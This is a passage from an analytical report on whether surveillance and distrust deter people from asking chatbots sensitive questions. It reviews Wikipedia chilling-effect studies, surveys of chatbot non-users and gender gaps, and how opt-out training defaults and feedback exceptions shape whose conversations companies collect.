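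The simplest comparison is between the averages. The 48 articles together had about 2.78 million views a month before June 2013 and 2.25 million afterwards, a fall of 19%. But an average can fall because readers were already drifting away. Penney therefore used an interrupted time series, a method that fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

views in month t = a + b × t + c × (1 from June 2013, otherwise 0) + d × (months since June 2013) + error

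Here a is the starting level, b is the monthly trend before the event, c is the jump at the event, and d is the change in the trend afterwards. A chill that sets in at once makes c negative, and one that spreads gradually makes d negative. Penney also controlled for the total number of views of English Wikipedia, in case the whole site was losing readers.

He ran the analysis on several sets of articles:

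| Articles | Immediate change in monthly views | As a share of May 2013 views | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 | −853,586 | −29% | Still rising slightly |
| 47, without "Hamas" | −540,318 | −18% | From 30,367 more views each month to 33,226 fewer |
| The 31 that raters found most sensitive | −262,075 | −27% | From rising to falling |
| 25 on security agencies, for comparison | −1,099 (not significant) | Close to zero | Slight rise (not significant) |

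The article on Hamas had about 72,000 views in a normal month, but 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were at war. The second spike came near the end of the data and pulled the later trend upwards. Without this article, that trend changes from a slight rise to a steady fall. Penney was right to report both versions, but the long-term result is fragile because it depends on one article in 48.

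In one spike, a year after the revelations, an article about an organisation that the US government lists as terrorist received more than a million views in a month. Penney suggests that curiosity about the war overrode readers' caution, or that the war brought in new readers who worried less. Either way, a strong reason to read about a topic can hide a chilling effect in the total view counts.

Penney argues that the findings favour conformity because there was no sign of anyone being prosecuted for reading Wikipedia, but this is weak support. People can fear an investigation even if none happens, and every article in the main analysis was on a terrorism list, so fear of investigation and conformity both predict a fall in views. Ratings of the topics by 415 people do not settle the question either. Their average likelihood of avoiding a topic if they knew the government was monitoring them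 was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), which is on the unlikely side of the midpoint.

### The dispute over the Wikipedia result

The study became evidence in a lawsuit against the NSA by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The US Justice Department, defending the NSA, hired the statistician Alan Salzberg to examine the study. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he called its method "deeply flawed".

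Salzberg's best argument concerns timing. Views of the 47 articles left after excluding the one on Hamas peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before Snowden's disclosures in June. Penney's model allows only one break and places it in June, so a decline that began earlier can still look like a sudden drop in June. *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) mentions the Boston Marathon bombings that April as one possible reason for the peak. Readers may have looked up terrorism after the attack and lost interest as coverage declined. Fitting the same model with the break in other months would show how unusual June was.

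The bombings are also a problem for the Google study. Its data began in January 2013, so the period before the revelations included the bombings and the searches that followed them. This could explain part of the fall in American searches for terms related to terrorism, but hardly the fall in searches about eating disorders in other countries.

Summer is another possible cause of the drop. Salzberg notes a trough in the summer of 2012, and Penney's model does not adjust for season. The four most-read articles on the list were about Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan. Few readers would be afraid to open these, but students may well look them up during term and ignore them in the holidays. Penney used a narrower set of 31 articles to address this kind of objection, and it also shows a large drop.

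Some of Salzberg's other arguments are weaker. For example, he found that 35 of the 48 articles had reached their highest monthly views before May 2013 and concluded that the revelations could not have caused their decline. But an article can peak during a news event in 2012 and still lose readers in June 2013. His count even suggests that readership was lower in the later period, though it doesn't show when or why the decline began. Including the two articles that peaked in May, 37 of the 48 peaked in the first 17 months and only 11 in the last 15. If peaks fell at random, about 25 would have come in the first 17 months.

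Salzberg also objected that only half of the monthly totals fell inside the 95% confidence interval on Penney's graph, when he expected about 95% of them to. That expectation applies to a prediction interval, which shows where individual months should fall. A confidence interval around a trend line shows the uncertainty about the average, so many individual months normally fall outside it.

The two experts also disagreed about adding together the data for the articles. The *Second Penney Declaration* (2019) defended this as normal practice in interrupted time series analysis. Salzberg replied that the articles differed systematically, and that adding up their data hid these differences and made the results look more certain than they were. When he ran Penney's model on the separate articles, the estimated effects were identical but less certain, and some were no longer statistically significant.

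The comparison articles are the weakest part of the design. A good comparison group follows the same trend as the main group until the event, so that any later difference is probably due to the event. Penney reports that the most sensitive terrorism articles were gaining readers before June 2013, while the articles on security agencies showed no clear trend. News about surveillance may also have led more people to read about security agencies, which would hide a general decline in readership of those articles.

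There is little evidence that the effect lasted. Penney's data ended in August 2014. Salzberg added figures from July 2015 to November 2018 and found no long-term decline from the level before the revelations. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers*, a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, adds that Penney counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. His control for total Wikipedia traffic included phones, so it could not correct for the move. A gradual shift to phones would produce a falling trend but not a sudden drop, so this flaw mainly undermines the claim of a lasting chill. Salzberg says his conclusion holds after correcting for mobile views.

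Penney also summarises a study by Sören Preibusch with similar findings. It examined searches on Microsoft's Bing and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity, from May 2013 to January 2014. People changed their behaviour after the revelations, but the changes "faded quickly".

Together, the studies make it plausible that sensitive searches fell modestly and temporarily after the revelations. Penney's estimates of an 18% to 29% fall are probably too high, because views of the articles he studied were already falling in May. The Google estimate of 5% covers only US searches, and the months before the revelations included the Boston bombings. Neither estimate is reliable enough to apply to another product.

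### From search engines to chatbots

Both natural experiments concern government surveillance, while people who distrust a chatbot company may worry about its staff, its advertisers or a data breach. These worries overlap when the authorities can demand a company's records. How much people react may also depend on how personal the surveillance seems. *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, a chapter by Tucker and Marthews, describes a driver who panics at the sight of a police car but barely thinks about mass surveillance. The police car suggests that the authorities are interested in that driver in particular, which a programme that collects everyone's data does not. Chatbot logs are more like mass surveillance, so most people may not feel watched most of the time.

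A cautious Wikipedia reader can only choose whether to open an article, but a cautious chatbot user can also ask a vaguer question, leave out their age or pretend to ask for a friend. Counting the topics people ask about would miss most of this caution.

*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest look at how people choose whether to ask sensitive questions. The researchers interviewed 14 women and four non-binary people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Half lived in states that ban abortion. Since the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, people in those states have had reason to fear that their digital records could be used as evidence.

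Fifteen of the 18 people were comfortable or neutral about using a chatbot for reproductive health in general, but 12 of them felt differently about abortion. In states with abortion bans, six people said they would avoid asking a chatbot about it because of the legal risk, and two said they would ask or had asked. In the other states, four said they would avoid asking and five said they would ask.

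Deterrence would produce a difference in this direction, but the numbers are tiny, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in three. The interviews also contain evidence for the wider account. One person in Virginia, where abortion is legal, faced no present danger but did not want to leave a record that someone might later subpoena. Eight people said exposure could lead to stigma or distress, for example over sexually transmitted infections.

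Fifteen participants deliberately held back information such as their names, ages or health details. One in Tennessee wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage but never did. Another kept her questions general and accepted that the answers would be general too. In company logs, the first person's question is missing, and the second person's questions look like casual enquiries from someone with no personal stake.

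Others asked freely despite the risk. One participant in Indiana, which bans abortion, gave a chatbot her location to find clinics for a friend. Another, in Ohio, described her symptoms during an abortion at home and asked when to worry about the bleeding. An urgent need can overcome fear, as the wars in Gaza seem to have done for Wikipedia readers.

Kaleva and colleagues recruited only people who had already used a chatbot for these subjects. This excluded anyone too frightened to try, so the interviews probably understate avoidance. They show that some people censor themselves with chatbots and why, but 18 interviews cannot show how common this is.

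### Evidence of abundant disclosure

Other research finds that people tell chatbots a great deal. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak et al., 2024) examines WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who shared their data in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. More than 70% of the queries studied contained some kind of personal identifier, even though WildChat's curators had already tried to remove such identifiers. Almost 15% mentioned a sensitive topic, such as sexual preferences or drug use, that a search for identifiers would miss.

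The 70% figure is less alarming than it sounds because most of the identifiers were names of people and organisations, and some of the names belonged to characters in stories. The 15% figure is more relevant here because these users had agreed to the collection of their conversations and raised sensitive subjects anyway. But they were anonymous volunteers, and Mireshghallah and colleagues warn that this arrangement may have attracted people with sensitive or forbidden requests. Someone who would never discuss drugs on an account in their own name could do so anonymously.

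In a larger study, *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected chats from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in August 2025. Users had made these chats public by creating links with each product's sharing feature. Of the 100,342 chats analysed, 8% contained private information, most often a location or personal details such as a name. In the longest chats, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation.

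Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users may become less cautious as a conversation goes on. They also acknowledge another possible explanation, that people often give background first and specific details later, when the problem requires them. If caution wears off, people will be most guarded in short conversations. But if people share details because the task requires them, the timing is only weak evidence of how they feel.

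An AI model detected the disclosures, and it agreed with human experts on 77.5% of a sample of 200 chats. It missed 31% of the chats in which the experts found private information. Mollaeefar and colleagues regard their 8% figure as a lower limit for chatbot use in general, because people had chosen to share these chats. They are probably right, and the health figures support them. The model found 327 disclosures about health, or about one for every 300 chats, while 47% of ChatGPT users in the survey by Tran and colleagues said they discussed health with it. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a rate per chat and the second is a share of users, but a gap this wide suggests that people don't share most of their medical questions.

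The most direct evidence on whether people tell chatbots secrets comes from DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026. Among respondents who used AI, 32% had told a chatbot something that they had kept from a friend, relative, colleague, doctor or therapist. Only 14% of all respondents mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data. The exact percentages deserve some suspicion because the results are unweighted and DuckDuckGo has a commercial interest in them. It runs a private chatbot service that competes with the major ones, and findings that people confide in chatbots without understanding the risks help to sell it.

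A chilling effect is possible even though a third of users confide secrets in chatbots. People may ask a chatbot questions they are too embarrassed to ask another person, yet withhold questions they are afraid to put on record. Ten of Kaleva's 18 participants valued chatbots for being compassionate, private and free of judgment. A teenager who hides a pregnancy from her parents may find a chatbot the safest listener available, but she may avoid it if she thinks the police could read the log.

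People also can't fear an observer they don't know about. In DuckDuckGo's survey, only 25% knew that the authorities can obtain chats by subpoena. Much of today's candour may be due to this lack of knowledge, in which case a well-publicised prosecution could change behaviour quickly. Such news would matter less if people are candid because they need answers or don't mind being observed, which is equally possible. The weak link between privacy concern and sharing fits either explanation.

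### Questions that never reach the log

Conversation logs alone cannot settle the matter, because they record only the questions that people asked. The number in the log is a product of two quantities:

questions asked = people who have the question × share of them who ask it

A company's logs contain only the questions people choose to ask. Suppose it receives 400 questions about abortion from each of two states with the same number of users. In the first state, 500 people had such a question and 100 of them (20%) did not ask it. In the second, 1,000 people had one and 600 (60%) did not ask. A developer who treats the number of logged questions as a measure of demand would wrongly conclude that the two states have equal need.

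Disclosure studies have this limitation too. Counting sensitive remarks in WildChat or in shared chats shows that some people make them, but not how many others thought of the same question and didn't ask it. Many people could therefore be holding back even if the logs contain many sensitive remarks.

Natural experiments partly solve this problem by comparing people's questions before and after a shock. If the underlying need stays the same, a fall in questions reveals avoidance. But this method detects only new avoidance. Someone who has never trusted a chatbot with medical questions has no earlier questions to compare, so the fall doesn't include them. Finding such people requires information from outside the logs, such as survey answers about what they wanted to ask but didn't.

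### The court order and the indexed chats of 2025

Two events in 2025 could have served as natural experiments on chatbot users. In a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The same year, it emerged that search engines had indexed chats that people had shared by public link, so strangers could find them. The providers responded to public anger by removing the links from search results, as Mollaeefar and colleagues describe.

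The order made deletion less reliable and gave courts more material to examine, so the deterrence account predicts that people would ask fewer questions about legally risky subjects. The conformity account predicts fewer embarrassing questions of every kind after the indexing, because employers, neighbours and relatives could see what people had asked.

None of the chatbot studies described here compares people's questions before and after either event. WildChat's chats were collected too early, Mollaeefar and colleagues collected theirs in a single month, and the interviews and DuckDuckGo's survey each questioned people only once. Publicly shared chats would also be a poor source, because the providers changed the sharing feature and removed old chats, so a drop in shared chats would reflect both users' caution and the companies' decisions.

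A convincing study of the order would need usage data from ChatGPT and from at least one rival that the order did not cover. Software could sort questions into topics without anyone reading them, and researchers would compare the change in sensitive questions on the two services:

effect of the order = percentage change on ChatGPT − percentage change on the rival

Suppose sensitive questions per 1,000 users fell by 8% on ChatGPT and by 3% on the rival. Summer holidays and news events should affect both services, so the estimated effect would be the difference, a fall of about 5 percentage points. To avoid the problem with Penney's comparison articles, researchers would first check that the two services had followed the same trend for several months. They would also need to track ordinary topics such as cooking, in case people were leaving ChatGPT for some other reason, and they would need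 to track legally risky topics separately from embarrassing ones.

The study would have to be large. If only a quarter of users heard about the order and they cut their sensitive questions by 20%, the total would fall by 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, researchers would need about 12,000 sensitive questions from each service both before and after the order, even if every question came from a different person. If one message in 1,000 concerned the topic, they would need about 12 million messages from each service in each period. The companies have that much data, but few outsiders have access to it.

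Usage data would still not show where the missing questions went. A panel of volunteers who let researchers record their web use could show whether people moved to a search engine or another chatbot, although people who dislike being observed would rarely join. Researchers could also use short weekly surveys to ask people whether they had wanted to ask a chatbot something but decided against it. A company could run an experiment, showing a random half of its users a plain reminder of who can obtain their chats and comparing what the two halves then ask. News events would affect both halves alike, so the comparison would show how much people's current openness depends on not knowing who can read their chats.

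## Who does not use chatbots, and how distrust contributes

A company's logs lack the questions that users are afraid to ask, as well as every question from people who never open a chatbot and so never see its privacy settings.

### Half of US adults

For Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026), the US polling organisation surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, and 51% said they never use a chatbot. The figure was 77% among people aged 65 and over. A simple ratio shows how far this distorts the population of users:

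representation = share of the group who use chatbots ÷ share of all adults who use them

A group with a value of 1 makes up the same share of users as of adults. The table shows these values, calculated from figures in the survey's full report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

| Group | Use a chatbot | Representation among users | Have heard nothing about chatbots |
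|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 1.35 | 5% |
| Aged 30–49 | 61% | 1.24 | 7% |
| Aged 50–64 | 42% | 0.86 | 11% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 0.47 | 30% |
| Lower income | 41% | 0.84 | 20% |
| Middle income | 49% | 1.00 | 10% |
| Upper income | 66% | 1.35 | 4% |

Among chatbot users, the proportion aged 65 and over is less than half that among all adults. Older adults' share of conversations is probably smaller still, because they are also less likely to use chatbots every day.

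Some older people don't use chatbots because they haven't heard of them, rather than because they distrust them. Among people aged 65 and over, 30% have heard nothing about chatbots. Assuming none of them use chatbots, they make up about four in ten non-users in that age group. Among people who have heard of chatbots, about 33% of those aged 65 and over use one, compared with 69% of those under 30, so lack of awareness explains only part of the age gap.

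Like other survey panels, Pew's may miss some distrustful people. Pew recruits from random postal addresses, which is better than relying on volunteers, but the cumulative response rate was only 3%.

### What non-users say

Pew Research Center asked non-users how much each of five possible reasons explained why they didn't use chatbots.

| Reason | Major reason | Minor reason | Not a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
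| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% | 16% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% | 20% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% | 23% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% | 44% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% | 85% |

The row on personal information is the closest to measuring trust in how companies handle data, while the row on accuracy is about trust in chatbots' answers. More than a quarter of all US adults don't use chatbots and say concern about their personal information is a major reason. They would not necessarily all start using chatbots if companies became more trustworthy.

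Many non-users have more than one reason for not using chatbots. Out of 1,000 adults, 510 are non-users, of whom about 275 gave privacy as a major reason and 306 gave lack of interest. These add up to more than 510, so at least 71 people gave both. About 82 of the 510 said that lack of interest played no part. If lack of interest is enough to keep someone away, greater trust could bring in at most those 82 people, and fewer if some of them also have other reasons. The number could be higher, though, because distrust can cause lack of interest. Someone who assumes that chatbots spy on them may not bother to find out what they do.

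People can also agree with a reason that played little part in their decision. About a quarter of non-users had heard nothing about chatbots, and 79% of non-users gave privacy as a major or minor reason for not using them. These shares add up to slightly more than 100%, so at least a few people who had heard nothing about chatbots still gave privacy as a reason. They may have been expressing a general unease about technology.

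Many users share this worry. In the same survey, 71% of all adults expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure. Even if every non-user expected this, at least 41% of users must have too. Most of the users Zou surveyed were also worried. Non-users may worry more intensely, but being worried doesn't by itself distinguish them from users.

Only 5% of non-users said they were extremely or very likely to start using a chatbot within a year, and another 16% said somewhat likely. These figures reflect people's expectations under present conditions. To learn how many would join if trust rose, researchers could offer the same chatbot to two random groups of non-users and give one group a binding promise that nobody would keep or read their chats. If, for example, 12% of that group and 9% of the other started using it, the promise would have added three users for every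 hundred people who received it.

### Age, knowledge and distrust

Without such an experiment, the best available method is to compare people who differ in trust but are otherwise similar. Aldasoro, Armantier and colleagues (2024) did this in *The gen AI gender gap*, using a February 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey of 890 US household heads. Respondents said whether they had used tools such as ChatGPT in the past year. They also rated their worries about data breaches and misuse, their trust in AI and in various institutions, and their knowledge of AI.

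The study is mainly about gender, but its regressions also show how age relates to AI use. With income, education and other characteristics held constant, a 70-year-old's odds of having used AI (the chance of having used it divided by the chance of not having used it) were about 30% of a 30-year-old's. If a factor explains this gap, controlling for it should move the figure closer to 100%. Controlling for answers on privacy and trust raised it only to 31%, while controlling for self-rated knowledge instead raised it to 47%. Adding controls to this kind of regression can hide a small effect, but these results suggest that distrust explains little of the age gap and knowledge explains more.

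Controlling for knowledge is difficult, however, because people learn about chatbots by using them. Low knowledge can therefore be a result of not using them as well as a cause. Suppose a woman avoids ChatGPT because she distrusts OpenAI, and therefore knows little about it. The regression would attribute some of her non-use to her lack of knowledge, even though distrust caused both. Aldasoro and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge and use go together and that their findings are not necessarily causal.

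Comparisons between political parties also suggest a weak link between distrust and not using chatbots. In Gottfried and colleagues' data, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, yet 50% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans used chatbots. Democrats were also more likely to have heard a lot about chatbots, which may have offset the effect of their greater distrust.

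General attitudes to AI predict chatbot use even less consistently. Adults under 30 use chatbots the most, but 48% expect AI to harm society, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over. But Asian adults are the most hopeful about AI's effect on their own lives and the most likely to use chatbots (70%), and this difference remains after controlling for age, gender, income and education.

### The gender gap

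The gap in chatbot use between men and women is a useful test because researchers attributed part of it to distrust shortly before it narrowed. In the New York Fed survey, 50% of men and 37% of women had used generative AI. The table shows the gap in the regressions by Aldasoro and colleagues.

| What the regression holds constant | Women less likely to have used AI by |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5 percentage points |
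| Demographic characteristics | 10.4 |
| Demographics, privacy and trust | 7.5 |
| Demographics, perceived benefits and risks | 8.4 |
| Demographics and knowledge of AI | 0.5 |

These reductions overlap, because people who know more about AI also tend to trust it more. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore used a decomposition whose result doesn't depend on the order of the controls. They attributed about 74% of the explained gap to knowledge and about 13% to privacy and trust.

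Data trust may account for little of even that 13%. The researchers write that men reported lower privacy concern, but their own averages show no such difference. Men and women both rated the risk of data breaches at 5.71 out of 7, and the risk of data abuse at 5.77 and 5.79. They also had similarly low trust in big technology companies to store their data safely. The clear differences were in how much they trusted AI compared with humans. In medicine, for example, men averaged 3.09 and women 2.45. Women in this survey seem to have doubted the technology's judgment more than men did, without being more worried about their data.

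Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, give concern about risk a larger role. They analysed 9,172 responses to two UK government surveys from 2023 and 2024, in which 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI at least weekly for personal purposes. Among people who saw AI as a risk to mental health, the gap between men and women was 16.8 percentage points. They also trained models to predict who used AI frequently, and their measure of perceived risk contributed more to the predictions for women than for men.

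This is weak evidence about data trust, because the measure combines data privacy with mental health, the climate and jobs. The models were also only modestly accurate. Given one frequent user and one other person, they picked the frequent user 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stephany and Duszynski don't present their results as causal.

Among people concerned about both mental health and data privacy, the gap between men and women in frequent use was 38.9 percentage points. At least 38.9% of the men in that group must therefore have been frequent users, nearly twice the rate for men overall. Heavy use by worried men helped create the gap, so a wider gap among worried people doesn't necessarily mean that worry keeps women away. The most worried Alipay users likewise opened the most mini-programs. Some of the groups in this analysis may contain only about 50 people,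 so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

By 2026, most of the US gender gap in chatbot use had closed. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that 39% of men and 28% of women had used a chatbot in 2024, and that 50% of men and 47% of women used one in February 2026, though the wording of the question changed slightly between the surveys. Women were now almost as likely as men to use chatbots, but they remained more pessimistic about AI. A third of women expected it to affect them badly and 17% expected it to affect them well, while men were evenly split.

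Men still use chatbots more often than women, with 27% of men and 20% of women using them daily. Frequency matters for training data because a daily user can supply many more conversations than an occasional one. The British study measured weekly use, so concern about risk could still help explain this difference.

### Guessing gender from names

OpenAI's figures show an even larger change. Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) reports OpenAI's estimate that up to 80% of users were male in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release. Among users whose names OpenAI could classify, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by July 2025, according to its *How people are using ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) says people with such names now account for most usage worldwide.

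OpenAI doesn't ask for users' gender. The documentation for the first release of its usage data describes how OpenAI compares first names with outside lists and counts a name only if more than 95% of the people who have it are of one gender. Names such as Alex drop out. This is a reasonable way to follow a trend, but it can misstate the balance at any one time. Suppose ChatGPT had 500 women and 500 men as users, and the lists could classify 390 of the women's names and 360 of the men's:

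apparent share of women = 390 ÷ (390 + 360) = 52%

A small difference in how many names the lists recognise could therefore turn an even split into a female majority. It is much less likely to explain a rise from 37% to 52%, unless the mix of countries and names changed a great deal. Some of the rise could come from ChatGPT growing fastest in poorer countries over this period, but the gender gap narrowed similarly in the US surveys, which don't rely on names.

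Large local gaps can also exist despite a global balance. In Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali, people with masculine names still dominate usage. OpenAI leaves out countries where it can't classify at least half of active users' names, so gaps there would not appear. The figures cover only individual accounts, so they provide limited information about use at work.

### Trust and use across countries

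If distrust strongly limited use, we would expect few people to use AI without trusting it. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. They counted anyone who deliberately used AI at least every few months as a regular user, and defined trust as willingness to rely on an AI system's output or share information with it. That definition combines trust in a system's answers with trust in how it handles data.

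*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025), a summary of survey results, reports that 58% of people in advanced economies used AI regularly but only 39% trusted it. At least 19% of people, or about a third of regular users, must therefore have used AI without trusting it. In emerging economies, 80% used it and 57% trusted it. The differences between the two groups of countries remain after controlling for age and education.

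The researchers also compared employees in 17 countries in 2022 and 2024. The share who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while the average score for trust in AI at work fell from 4.5 to 4.3. Use rose in all 17 countries, and trust fell in 15 of them. In South Korea, 67% of employees used AI in 2024, although trust was below the average for the 17 countries. Employees in Finland were more likely to use AI than those in Germany (57% against 50%), despite trusting it less.

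Trust still seems to matter, because countries with more trust generally had more use. The correlation across the 17 countries in 2024 was about 0.93. Use also tended to grow less where trust fell more:

| Country | Change in trust score, 2022 to 2024 | Change in employees using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | −0.6 | +2 points |
| Brazil | −0.5 | +8 points |
| United Kingdom | −0.1 | +23 points |
| United States | +0.1 | +29 points |

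Across all 17 countries, the correlation between the two changes was about 0.75. Leaving out India and China, where nearly everyone already used AI at work, barely changes this. Distrust could produce this pattern by slowing adoption without stopping it, but the pattern would also appear if people came to trust AI by using it, or if employers who introduced AI well increased both trust and use. The changes in trust are small, the scores are rounded, and Gillespie and colleagues surveyed different people each time. Employees may also use AI because their managers expect it, so use at work could be less sensitive to trust than use at home.

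### Different companies, different users

Someone who distrusts one company can use another company's chatbot, in which case only the first company lacks their data. The main US chatbots already differ in who uses them. Pew Research Center found that 44% of men and 44% of women use ChatGPT, but men are more likely than women to use Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Claude. For Claude the figures are 9% of men and 4% of women, and for Grok 11% and 4%. Assuming equal numbers of men and women in the population, men make up about 69% of Claude's users, 73% of Grok's and 46% of Meta AI's.

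These differences may not reflect trust. Many people start using Copilot through an employer, for instance. Even the greater trust that Zou found among an assistant's own users may result from using it. Whatever the cause, a company that trains mainly on its own users' conversations learns from a different group of people than its rivals do.

A controversy could widen such differences, and could change a small company's data more than a large one's. Imagine a chatbot with 1,000 users and a rival with 200, where 30% of each care strongly about privacy. After a scandal at the larger company, 100 of its privacy-conscious users move to the rival. The share of privacy-conscious users falls from 30% to 22% at the larger company and rises from 30% to 53% at the smaller one. Neither company's users now resemble the public, even though nobody has stopped using chatbots.

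Counts of users would capture only part of such a shift. The shares of adults who use each of the seven chatbots in the survey add up to 116%, but only 49% use any chatbot, so the average user has about 2.4 of them. A woman who loses trust in OpenAI might keep using ChatGPT for recipes but take her medical questions to Claude. She would still count as a ChatGPT user, though she would ask it about different topics. Measuring this would require following the same people across several chatbots before and after a controversy, and recording which chatbots they use and what they ask each one.

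## How consent settings decide whose conversations are used

A setting in a chatbot user's account determines whether the company may train on what they write. Barrett reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026) that most major chatbots use consumers' conversations unless the user objects, which is an opt-out default. Under an opt-in default, the company would need permission first. Many people never change their settings, so the default can affect the supply of data more than people's opinion of the company does.

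### The main chatbots compared

The table gives the rules for four chatbots, based on OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* as of November 2026, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* as of October, and help pages from Microsoft and Anthropic dated May to August.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on personal chats | Yes, by default | While "Keep activity" is on | Unless the user switches it off | Unless the user refuses |
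| How to refuse | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Turn off "Keep activity" | Turn off model improvement in privacy settings | Turn off two settings, for conversations and for voice |
| How long chats are kept | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default, 72 hours after refusal | 5 years with permission, 30 days without | 18 months by default |
| Human review after refusal | For abuse, support and legal matters | For safety | For safety, among other possible reasons | Yes, with no way to refuse |
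| Business accounts | Not used by default | Separate terms may apply | Not used by default | Work accounts not used |

Users who refuse to let their chats be used for training lose more features on some chatbots than on others. A ChatGPT user who refuses keeps their chat history and loses nothing else. A Gemini user who turns off "Keep activity" stops building up a chat history, can't connect Gemini to Google Workspace, and can't give it tasks that need a remote browser. Claude users who refuse also gain some privacy, because their chats are stored for 30 days instead of five years, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*. If Google and Anthropic published their refusal rates, the gap would partly reflect these differences, so it would be a poor measure of which company people trust more.

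Opting out once may not cover everything. ChatGPT's main setting doesn't apply to the extra context that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, can collect from a user's project, and voice conversations have their own control. Opting out on Copilot stops training, but Microsoft can still use the conversations for general product improvements and advertising. People also have to opt out with each company separately. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) gives instructions for six chatbots, and the average US chatbot user uses more than two.

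Companies also exclude some people without asking them. Microsoft does not train on Copilot conversations from anyone under 18, anyone who isn't signed in, or anyone in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam. It says more varied conversations help its models understand regional languages and cultural references. By that reasoning, Copilot should learn less about Korean and Vietnamese users than about others, however much those users trust Microsoft. OpenAI, unlike Microsoft, trains on conversations from people who use ChatGPT without signing in, unless they turn training off in their browser.

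Business accounts reverse the default, so their conversations are used only if the organisation agrees. A hospital's decision covers every nurse who uses its account. If few organisations agree, the training data will contain professional questions mainly from people who work for themselves or use personal accounts at work. Those people probably differ from employees of large hospitals and law firms, but the AI companies publish no figures showing by how much.

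Opting out of AI training is harder with Meta AI, at least in the United States. A form that people shared on X in 2025 as a way to opt out only lets them report answers that contain someone's personal information, according to the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. David Evan Harris, who teaches AI ethics at the University of California, Berkeley, told PolitiFact that Americans have no standardised legal right to opt out because no federal rules cover AI training. In the European Union, Meta sends users a notice with a link to an objection form, according to its *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025).

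One person can also make other people's words available for training. Meta doesn't train on private messages unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI features, a condition it clarified in March 2026. If someone asks Meta AI to summarise a group chat, the other members' messages could enter the training data even if they have never used a chatbot.

### Ratings that override a refusal

When a user rates a response, the company can use the whole conversation even if the user has opted out, as in the example of the antidepressant question. On ChatGPT and Claude, this exception covers only the rated conversation. If a Gemini user has turned off "Keep activity" and then sends feedback, Google can use the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. Trained staff review this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the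 user's account.

Suppose a woman who has refused to let her conversations be used for training uploads an eviction letter to Gemini in the morning and asks about it. In the evening, she sends feedback about a bad recipe. Google's rule allows it to collect the eviction letter along with the recipe. On Claude, the same feedback would share only the recipe conversation. Claude's rule also excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied it into the chat.

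The exception can also apply to business accounts. Anthropic's *Is my data used for training* says that feedback on its commercial products can make the conversation available, so an employee who gives feedback may release a conversation that the default would have protected. OpenAI gives organisations more control on its developer platform, where users see a button for sharing feedback and the conversation only if the organisation has turned it on.

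Companies have a good reason to want the conversation, since developers learn little from a thumbs-down if they can't see the answer being rated. They could still ask for permission when the user clicks. OpenAI's help page shows a feedback form that warns that the company may train on the current chat. A user who continues has made a new decision about that conversation if they read the warning, but not if they clicked by habit.

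Safety rules create further exceptions to these settings. Anthropic, for example, makes one for flagged conversations. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives approved users access for sensitive security work, even if those users have turned off training for their accounts.

Because of these exceptions, people who refuse training still supply some data, but the conversations are unusual. Suppose 1,000 people refuse training and have 100 conversations each. If they rate 1% of those conversations, the company can use 1,000 of the 100,000. Most of the rated conversations will contain an answer good or bad enough to make someone react. A developer who treated them as typical would overestimate how often these users are delighted or annoyed.

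### What a default does to the price of data

Defaults affect how much people value their data, as well as whether they bother to change a setting. *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (Lin and Strulov-Shlain, 2023) measured this with 5,028 US Facebook users aged 18 to 64. The researchers recruited 2,010 through Facebook adverts and 3,018 through Prolific in early 2022, and left the exact topic out of the invitations so that people who care about privacy would not stay away.

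Participants put a price on five kinds of data: their profile page, posts, likes, list of friends and followers, and answers to the survey. For each kind, they saw a list of prices and said whether they would share the data at each one. They then typed the lowest amount they would accept, or said they would not share at any price.

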